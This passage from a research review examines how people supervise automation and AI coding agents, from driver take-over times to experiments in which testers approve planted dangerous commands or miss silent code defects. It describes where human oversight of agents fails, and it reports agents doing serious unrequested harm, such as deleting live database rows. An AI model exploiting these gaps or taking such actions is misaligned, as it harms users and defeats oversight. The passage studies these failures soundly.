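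But more automation does not always reduce awareness. In a later experiment with a different control task, Endsley and Kaber found better awareness and higher workload at higher levels of automation (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999).

### Better routine work, worse recovery

Most of these experiments were small, so in 2014 a group of researchers including Wickens and Onnasch combined 18 of them in a meta-analysis. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher if a system does more of the work at a given stage, or if it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing actions and carrying them out.

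The researchers ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and compared that ranking with people's results. A correlation of +1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after the automation broke down. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The robotic-arm experiment described earlier also showed it.

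The trade-off was much steeper in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose actions. The correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. Coding agents are well past the boundary between these two kinds of system. But only nine of the 18 experiments measured manual recovery, and apparently just two of these six did, so the −0.90 is fragile. The method also counted whether differences were statistically significant and ignored their size, so it cannot show how many seconds or errors the extra automation adds.

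Most participants were students, though the three experiments with experts showed no clear difference from the rest. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, still doubted that the effect applied to complex professional work. They studied licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator, using a computer system that helped the crews carry out procedures. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation, and they handled failures no worse.

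In their reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation never failed. The fault was a valve that would not close, and the computer system kept helping the crews as usual. The awareness test covered which readings were important, but not whether the crews knew their current values. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop.

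The objection about the valve matters most for agents. An agent might well help an expert deal with a server that breaks for some other reason, but the expert may still fail to cope when the agent itself breaks the server. Wickens and colleagues accept that how automation failures affect real operators in complex work is still an open question.

### How long drivers take

Studies of partly automated cars measure how many seconds drivers take to regain control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. It defined take-over time as the time from a warning or critical event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button to take control.

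Across 520 sets of results, the mean take-over time averaged 2.72 seconds. The means ranged from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, with the longest from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much various conditions changed the mean in comparisons within the same study.

| Condition | Average change in take-over time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 seconds | Six or more |
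| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds | Six or more |
| Doing a hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 seconds | Six or more |
| Receiving a request to take over, compared with none | −0.58 seconds | Six or more |
| Taking over for the second time, compared with the first | −1.00 seconds | Six or more |
| Having closed eyes beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds | Five or fewer |
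| Receiving a sound or vibration, compared with only a visual request | −1.41 seconds | Five or fewer |
| Having other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds | Five or fewer |

Drivers with more time use some of it to check their mirrors or adjust their position, so a driver with a long take-over time may have been able to act sooner. Some drivers react quickly but brake or swerve dangerously, so a short take-over time is not necessarily good. The measure ends at the driver's first action, whether or not that action prevents a crash.

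The average probably understates how long an unprepared supervisor needs. Most of the studies tested the same people under several conditions, and people were a second faster when they had already taken over once. A developer whose agent makes its first serious mistake after months of good work has had no such practice. The average also leaves out drivers who never reacted, because they had no take-over time to record.

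Crashes depend mainly on the slowest drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that take-over times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. Suppose times average 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds, and have the long tail typical of reaction times (a log-normal distribution). About one driver in 17 would then need more than five seconds, and one in a hundred more than seven. Even twice the average time would be too short for some drivers.

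Supervising automation also makes drivers act later. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers who watched the road while the car steered and controlled its own speed responded to hazards later than manual drivers, and had less time left before a collision when they responded. Most of the manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard.

### Seeing the hazard and still crashing

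An obvious remedy is to make drivers watch the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars tested how well that works in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the automation would not avoid.

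Reminders to supervise kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility did not prevent these crashes either.

Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers wrongly expected the car to deal with the object ahead. This expectation was natural after half an hour in which the car had handled everything. To act, a driver has to notice the object and also realise that the car will not deal with it. At first, a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that is not, so a driver who waits to see whether it will brake uses up the time needed to stop.

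A driver can notice a stationary car and still see no need to act, whereas the radiologists who looked straight at a gorilla did not notice it. An eye tracker or a steering wheel sensor cannot detect the driver's misunderstanding. Similarly, a developer may read and understand a delete command but assume the agent has already checked that the folder is safe to remove.

The 28% can't be used as an estimate for public roads, because each driver faced a single staged event and people on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe. But the result is strong evidence against treating a supervisor's gaze as proof of supervision, because the drivers complied fully with the reminders.

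### One person with many machines

Each of these drivers supervised one vehicle. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, studied people supervising many. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight, redirecting them to urgent new targets while also doing other tasks.

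With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three performance measures, and their situation awareness was worse too. That number is close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers were handling when they missed most conflicts in the experiment described earlier. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance starts to fall significantly once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

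A limit below 100% makes sense because this measure of busy time counts only time spent carrying out tasks, and people also need time to look for what needs attention next. The result fits the earlier calculation that a review load below one can still cause trouble, although review load also includes reading time. The 70% limit came from one simulated job and may not hold for other jobs.

The number of missiles one person can supervise cannot be applied to agents, because a missile that stays on course may need no attention for several minutes, while a coding agent may need a decision every 40 seconds. Waiting time, which Cummings and Mitchell added to the fan-out formula, is a more useful measure because it shows when the supervisor is falling behind.

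Supervisors also have to regain context each time they switch to another machine. Van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen (2018) studied this in *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*, using a simulated ship that automatically holds its position with its propellers. Twenty-two students with no experience of the job monitored nine fluctuating readings for signs of trouble, and in some runs the researchers interrupted them.

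An aid that pointed out significant changes helped the students recover their awareness after an interruption, but it increased their workload when nobody interrupted them. This suggests that someone returning to a machine needs different information from someone who has been watching it. Experienced operators might need less help, but they were too scarce for the researchers to test.

### Long quiet missions

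Supervisors with less to do face the opposite problem, boredom. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth, Cummings and colleagues quote a Predator drone pilot who described spending 12 hours over a house, trying to stay awake until somebody walked out. They recreated this kind of work with nine students, who each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions, with only six targets to find per session.

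The mission required the students to be busy for 2.1% of the time, or about five minutes in four hours. They spent 14.6% of the time, or about 35 minutes, working with the controls, because they gave themselves extra tasks such as changing where the vehicles searched. Although they had books, laptops, snacks and each other's company, they gave the screen their full attention 64% of the time and ignored it completely only 12% of the time. They gave it less attention in the second session.

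These students were probably unusually attentive. They earned $400 each and competed for a $250 prize, and most scored low on a test of how easily they get bored. In a similar study by Hart in 2010, participants were distracted about 44% of the time.

Some distracted operators still performed well. The best performer in Hart's study ignored the screen about 10% of the time. The second-best ignored it about 45% of the time but did almost as well, by switching regularly between the mission and other activities. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tried to encourage this habit with chimes that sounded more often, then less often, in a regular cycle. The chimes did not improve the students' scores, and if anything made them worse. Some students were already attentive and did not understand why the chimes were sounding.

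The most distracted student scored above average with the chimes, but one person's result proves little. The experiment does show that people with a low workload are free to choose where to direct their attention, and that their choices vary widely. Regular glances may be enough for targets that stay in place until found, but not for an error that lasts a few seconds.

### Comparing vehicles with software

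Developers supervising agents may not be able to react as quickly as drivers do. The average driver takes over in 2.72 seconds, less than the nine seconds the PocketOS deletion took, but that time starts with an alarm or a visible hazard, and an agent deleting the wrong database may produce neither. The driver also has a familiar response ready, while a developer has to read a command and work out what it will do before knowing whether to stop it.

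Vehicles take time to cover distance, which gives their supervisors time to react. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes about seven seconds to reach an obstacle 200 metres away, and the driver sees the obstacle grow larger as the car approaches. Braking too late to avoid a collision still reduces the speed of impact. Software, however, can complete an irreversible act with a single request, as at PocketOS, and there may be no warning beforehand.

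The U.S. Air Force report accepts that some events are too fast for people, such as cyber-attacks, where defences may need to react within milliseconds. It also describes an F-16 system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, takes over at the last possible instant, and returns control to the pilot once the wings are level. This is the kind of automatic response Bainbridge recommended. It is harder to build for a coding agent because deleting a folder, unlike flying into the ground, is usually harmless.

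Take-over times matter much less for a software agent that waits for approval than for a car, which cannot stop mid-motorway while its driver decides what to do. The drivers who crashed while watching the obstacle are the more relevant comparison, because the developer still has to realise that this request, unlike the ones before it, should be refused.

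## Controlled experiments with people supervising AI agents

A pause or a more prominent warning could help a supervisor who doesn't look at a harmful command, but it does little for one who looks at it and doesn't understand it. Experiments with AI agents and AI-written code give some idea of when each failure happens.

### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

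The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic compared them with auto mode, an automated check that approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The company's figures imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

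Adding a tester to the check would have helped very little. If either could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. At their overall rate they would have refused about 16, so those commands were probably harder for people too. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the check is better than constant approval prompts but pointed out that it still let 11% of the commands through.

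Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Confirmation fatigue seems to explain this decline, but it explains few of the total misses. If testers had kept up the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Turan's model of a tiring reviewer starts with perfect detection, which is far too optimistic.

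The fall is also weaker evidence than it appears. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points, not the same people as they tired. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the command's position.

The testers most likely missed the dangerous commands because they didn't read them. The commands were clearly dangerous, and people don't forget what a command does after answering 50 prompts. But the vendor recorded only whether testers approved each command, not whether they read it. Some may have read it and decided it didn't matter, since the test environment put none of their own code or customers at risk and gave them much less reason to refuse than a developer with a live database has.

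Other features of the design could have made the testers more careful than people at work. They knew someone was evaluating them, and every session contained a dangerous command, which is probably far more often than a developer sees one in practice. It is hard to say whether these features outweigh the effect of having nothing to lose.

With 1,053 testers, chance alone would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The comparison with the automated check is less certain, because Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to support making it the default. The company does not report how many harmless commands the check blocked in these sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. It also does not report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so their ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones cannot be separated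 from their general tendency to approve or refuse. The testers' level of expertise is also unclear. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in the text and as paid developers in a chart caption, without giving their experience.

People also approve unwanted actions when these are common and prompts are few. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group could set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, but mostly chose to have the agent ask each time. The agent carried out 148 of the 245 excessive actions in this group, and participants had personally approved 133 of those.

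Fatigue is an unlikely cause after so few prompts, and the prompts described each action in plain language. But Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as excessive, and participants may have understood such an action and been happy for the agent to take it. An approval therefore does not prove that the person failed to look or to understand.

### Looking only where the agent looks

A person supervising an agent has to follow both what it does and what it ignores. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using 16 shopping, social media and video sites they had built. Each site had one design meant to manipulate visitors, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent on the other eight, without knowing that the study was about manipulation.

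Participants watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent at work, with its plan in one panel and its actions in another. They could pause the recording, approve the agent's actions by letting the recording continue, or object by skipping the task. The table shows how often participants avoided some of the manipulations.

| Manipulation | Working alone | Supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful setting selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
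| Confusingly worded consent question | 45% | 82% |
| Extra item slipped into the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone did for ten of the 16 designs, equally often for four, and less often for two. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people, so one or two of them could account for the drop for registration.

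Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator by itself, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided those five least often, so the person and agent together did much worse when the outcome depended on the person than when the agent needed no help.

Supervision did help when the agent visibly did something people didn't expect. Some participants ended a task because the agent had accepted terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided a manipulation they had never noticed. Stopping an agent when it behaves unexpectedly is a useful habit, because a supervisor can do it without knowing exactly what is wrong. But the participants lost nothing by stopping, whereas someone who needs the product would still have to buy it some other way.

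Many of the lapses happened because participants weren't looking. Eight participants described switching back and forth between the panels, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Others looked only at the product the agent had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. The difference is small, but it goes against the idea that people examine the page more closely when an agent does the clicking.

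Thirteen participants also didn't understand why the agent had made a choice and had to guess, for instance by assuming that it had picked the cheapest product. Working out the agent's reasons distracted them from the page.

Participants could pause the recording, so a live agent would probably be harder to supervise. They also used fictional personal details, so they had less reason than real customers to worry about giving information away.

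### Checks that could not reveal the error

The people in these three experiments had to judge actions as they came. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, instead gave programmers as much time as they wanted to examine finished work. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the provided tests fail in two others, and contained a silent defect that the tests did not detect in the remaining two.

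The code for each task had to pass a set of tests before participants could hand it in. The instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functions and that passing did not guarantee the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges, taking account of refunds and cancellations. A silent defect made the program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund exposed the defect, because the program showed the full charge instead of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal it. Testing a cancelled charge was sensible, but it didn't check how the program handled refunds.

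Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in the 71 silent-defect cases with a usable result.

| Step reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired two more defects without going through all these steps, which brings the total to 28, or 39%. In six of the 43 failures, people relied on the required tests alone and did not look further. In another five, they had the revealing evidence in front of them but did not understand what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

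The remaining 28 failures are harder to classify. In 23, participants made only general checks, and in five they tested a reasonable but unrelated risk. None of these checks could have revealed the error. Some participants may not have known what could go wrong, while others may not have thought it worth the effort to find out. The interviews support both explanations. One participant accepted code without understanding all of it because the tests passed, and another said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more work.

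More skilled programmers repaired more of the silent defects. Self-described beginners repaired 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, so even the advanced group left more than four in ten unrepaired. The trend is plausible because better programmers can think of more ways for code to fail, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and one more success would have raised the beginners' rate by about eight percentage points.

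People who often handed AI agents long tasks were not detectably better at finding the defects than people who rarely did. This is consistent with the earlier distinction between knowing the subject and knowing the agent, but the research tool was new, so participants had little chance to use what they had learned about other agents' habits.

The type of defect mattered more than either kind of experience. Participants repaired the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one in 12 repaired an error that merged back-to-back gym classes into a single booking. To find that error, they had to test two classes where one ended at the exact minute the next began. The overall detection rate of 39% therefore reflects the choice of six defects as much as the participants themselves.

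### Confidence after a miss

Participants rarely suspected that they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was only slightly lower when they missed a defect than when they repaired one. Managers will therefore learn little by asking developers whether they are sure of an agent's work.

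Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat more informative. Sixteen participants repaired one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness nearly a point higher on a five-point scale for the one they repaired. But people used the scale differently, so a higher rating did not mean that one person had checked more than another.

Cases that ended in a repair took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the rest. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference does not prove that slower checking finds more errors. Participants who repaired a defect also spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye tracking and heart measurements did not reliably predict whether someone was about to miss a defect.

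A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only one of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The researchers call this suggestive, since the second figure comes from only six people. It would fit the older experiments, in which people kept checking automation that failed often but let their attention drift when it performed steadily. If the effect is real, a developer who has just caught an agent's obvious error may relax again after its next success.

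Seeing their own mistakes may have had a longer effect on participants. After three tasks, they learned whether their solutions were correct, and their repair rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, though practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. They were no more likely to do extra checking than before, but they recognised more defects when they did. One participant started looking for traps after failing a task that had seemed fine, which is reasonable in an experiment but hard to keep up for months at work.

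A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than most developers have. But the tasks were short exercises that affected no customers, so participants could have decided that careful checking was not worth their time.

### Understanding a single line

Even a programmer who looks directly at the right evidence may misread it. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, with almost no other demands on participants' attention. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true of a program's result and raises an error if it is not. Some researchers have proposed that developers review AI-written assertions instead of all the code, because there is much less to read.

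Eighty-six Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, each judged ten assertions in an online survey. Each assertion was either correct or subtly wrong, and appeared with a short function and a description of what the function should do. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong.

One function returned the numbers that two lists had in common, sorted and without repeats. The wrong assertion did not remove repeats from the first list, so it would have rejected a correct answer whenever that list contained a shared number twice. Of the people who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, compared with only 10% of those who saw the wrong one.

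In signal detection terms, these programmers had a d′ of about 0.6, whereas the earlier calculations assumed a d′ of 2 or 3 and supervisors still missed many dangerous requests. A developer who judged an agent's commands this poorly, and followed the same cost rule with one dangerous request in a thousand, would catch almost none of the dangerous ones. Commands may be easier to judge than assertions, which many programmers seldom write, so this result suggests that the earlier d′ values may be too high but doesn't estimate how many dangerous commands developers would catch.

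This is the clearest evidence that people can miss errors because they don't understand what they are checking. Participants typically spent more than a minute and a half on one line, knew that their job was to judge it, and had no agent to keep up with. Hurry may still have played a part, since people who wrongly accepted an assertion took an average of 97 seconds, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the error. Participants were about equally confident whether they caught the error or missed it.

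Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience, Python skill, practice at writing assertions or use of AI tools made people more accurate. This seems to conflict with the previous experiment, in which advanced programmers had an advantage. The results may differ because those programmers could run the code, and skill may help more with choosing a good test than with spotting a logical error by eye. The advantage was also measured in small groups, so it could be smaller than it looked.

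Written explanations didn't make participants more accurate either, even when a comment described the assertion exactly. When a comment left out part of what the assertion did, participants were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. Coding agents constantly produce summaries like these, and a developer who reads the summary first may feel that they understand the code when they understand only the summary.

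In a follow-up, ten programmers talked through their reasoning on 50 assertions. They did well when they could match the assertion against the description piece by piece and see that a requirement was missing. They often tried to construct a counterexample, but usually only after they suspected an error, and they had less reason to try when an assertion looked right. Seven of the 12 answers that relied at least partly on intuition were wrong.

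The functions were small and self-contained, and older AI models had written the assertions. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that does not make the remaining ones easier to see. The researchers expect people to do worse on larger programs, but a developer at work can run the code, consult a colleague or spend an hour on a doubtful line.

### The effort of checking

These experiments suggest that better supervision would take more work, which has its own drawback. Fan and colleagues measured this drawback with 60 people who did three Python tasks, according to CHI 2026 map's review of their paper, *When Help Hurts*. Participants worked without AI or with one of three assistants: one that suggested code as they typed, one they could chat with, and one that asked for structured instructions. All three assistants used the same AI model, so differences between them came from the interface.

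The assistants made people faster and more accurate and lowered the workload they felt, but they also created checking and repair work. Fan and colleagues measured this verification load by combining failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, how much of the code people rewrote, their pauses, and how often they switched between activities. Verification load statistically accounted for part of the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

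That link does not prove that checking caused the fatigue, because tired people may also make more errors and pause more often. The experiment took place mostly in a single session, and its assistants did not act on their own. It also did not measure missed errors the way the silent-defect experiment did, so it is evidence about why people might stop checking, but not about how often they do.

Reducing verification load could be a mistake if it means people pause less. Pauses count towards the load, but in the silent-defect experiment, people who repaired the error spent more of their time not typing. Cutting failed runs and needless switching would save effort without reducing scrutiny, but an interface that discourages people from stopping to think might make them feel better while they miss more errors.

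*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI help increased workload because the task was to understand code, not write it. An assistant can take over the writing, but someone trying to understand code still has to read it and must also compare it with the AI's explanation. People who knew the programming language better read more efficiently without AI, but their knowledge did not measurably reduce the extra workload from using AI.

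## Workplace records of repeated approvals and reviews

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they cannot show how people's scrutiny changes over months of work with the same system. Hospitals, browser makers and AI companies have records that cover much longer periods. These records usually show whether a person approved a request but not whether they read it, so it is hard to tell confirmation fatigue from good judgement.

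### Why approval rates rise

Suppose a developer refuses one in ten of an agent's prompts in the first week and one in a hundred by the third month. Habituation could explain the change, if the developer gradually stopped paying attention to the prompts because they look alike and nothing bad follows from approving them. The developer may instead have learned that the agent's requests are nearly always safe, and sensibly decided to spend less time on them. Or the agent may now send more requests than anyone could read.

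The difference matters most when a request is dangerous. A developer who has learned which requests are safe can still pause at a delete command, but one who approves requests out of habit approves it along with the rest.

A change in conditions should affect these processes differently. A habituated developer would look again if the prompt had a new layout, one who had learned the agent's error rate would read more closely after a failure, and one with too many prompts would read more of them on a quiet day. Researchers can seldom make these comparisons from logs of ordinary approvals, and more than one process can affect the same developer.

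### Alerts and alarms in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, but studies have found that doctors override between 49% and 96% of its alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of New York health centres to find out why. Over three and a half years, the software produced about 326,000 drug alerts and nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

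Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient was five percentage points higher. The number of patients a clinician saw made no detectable difference, so acceptance seems to have depended on how many reminders needed attention during a visit rather than on how busy the clinician was overall.

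If habituation were the main cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often later. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to check this for six new reminders, and only one, about flu vaccination for people over 65, followed the pattern. The researchers thought its acceptance fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. This is fairly weak evidence against habituation, since clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have stopped noticing them before the new ones arrived. However, in an earlier study that Ancker and colleagues cite, doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

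Some of the dismissals were probably reasonable, since a doctor who has already considered a reminder and decided against it has little reason to consider it again. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Ancker and colleagues did not check which dismissals were mistakes, but they cite a smaller study in which experts reviewed dismissals of drug alerts. The only factor linked to inappropriate dismissals was the number of unimportant alerts that arrived at the same time, which suggests that volume causes real errors.

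Doctors accepted 0.2% of drug alerts and nurse practitioners accepted 0.9%. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners rely on the alerts more because they have less training in pharmacology. If so, expertise made people more likely to dismiss a warning, though the records do not show whether the dismissals were correct.

Monitors that track patients' vital signs cause similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty found mainly negative effects, 14 found positive ones and four found a mixture, though these counts do not show how large the effects were. Frequent false alarms interrupted staff and led them to ignore alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was getting worse. Some hospitals switched alarms off because staff could not cope with them. Ignoring an alarm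 is a clearer failure than dismissing a repeated reminder.

Clinicians' reports of fatigue can be misleading. In the interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some participants said useless alerts tired them less than other alerts because they did not rely on the useless ones. A developer who feels no fatigue from approval prompts may likewise have stopped reading them. Clinicians also quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. Approval prompts are often similarly badly timed because they interrupt a developer who wants the task finished.

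### Browser warnings

Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million security warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People ignored 9% to 23% of warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, depending on the browser and the threat. When the browser could not verify a site's identity, they ignored 33% of Firefox's warnings and 70% of Chrome's.

Nearly all the warnings about malicious and fraudulent sites were correct, while many identity warnings came from harmless mistakes in how a site was set up. People therefore paid more attention to the kind of warning that was usually right, as they would if they had learned from experience.

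Chrome's users ignored identity warnings twice as often as Firefox's users, and false alarms do not explain the difference. Firefox required three clicks to continue and remembered the decision by default, whereas Chrome required one click and repeated the warning on every visit. Repeating the warning could have habituated Chrome's users, but it also affects the count, because someone who visited the same misconfigured site ten times could add ten ignored warnings to Chrome's total and only one to Firefox's.

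Akhawe and Felt also found that people paid less attention to warnings when they were more frequent, and that technically skilled people seemed to ignore them more often. They identified skilled users partly by their use of early test versions of the browsers, a rough guide to skill. These users may have been better at recognising false alarms, or they may have been overconfident.

People heeded warnings more often in daily life than in laboratory studies, where 55% to 80% clicked through identity warnings similar to Firefox's. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe or because they wanted to finish the task. Developers may therefore do better at work than the 1,053 testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. But developers may see a hundred approval prompts in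 a day, whereas browser warnings are fairly rare and fill the screen.

### Approving an agent's actions

According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. The company thinks many of them click through by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove this, because careful reviewers can also approve nearly everything. In the earlier calculation, where one request in a thousand was dangerous, a supervisor with a d′ of 2 read every request and still approved more than 98% of them. The approval rate would also be the same whether users refused the worst 3% of requests or a random 3%.

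Most agent actions are also fairly harmless, so a developer who approves everything will usually be right. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an AI model classified nearly a million agent actions on the company's service for software developers and rated only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they evidently still read some of what the agent shows them. A plan is easier to judge than a single command, and changing it early can save a lot of work. Because people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, the 39% figure does not measure how well they spot danger.

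Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as allowing any Python program. Allowing any Python program gives the agent almost as much freedom as allowing any command, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks.

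A developer might write an allow-rule after careful thought or out of irritation, and the settings file looks the same in both cases. Either way, the developer no longer reviews commands that match the rule, including dangerous ones they did not foresee.

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those that used the automated check, auto mode.

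The comparison favours the automated check, but Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems. The safety system may also have flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer. Users may not have approved the harmful actions in the manual sessions, because an allow-rule could have let them through without a prompt. Since the sample contained only flagged sessions, the percentages do not show how common such harm is in everyday use.

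### How experience changes supervision

Claude Code users more often let the agent run without manual approval as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns (the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

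Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with experienced users watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical and reported that these users do not intervene much more often. Interruptions should increase somewhat even if users are no more watchful, because someone who sees no approval prompts can object only by interrupting. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

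Most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. An AI model classified 500,000 of them, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption also comes too late to stop an action that takes a few seconds, such as the PocketOS deletion. Experienced users may be better at keeping a task on course but less able to prevent a sudden, irreversible error.

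Experts can also have more to check. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated each user's knowledge of the task. A novice's instruction typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 240 words a minute, the expert would need more than 13 minutes to read the output, compared with two and a half minutes for the novice.

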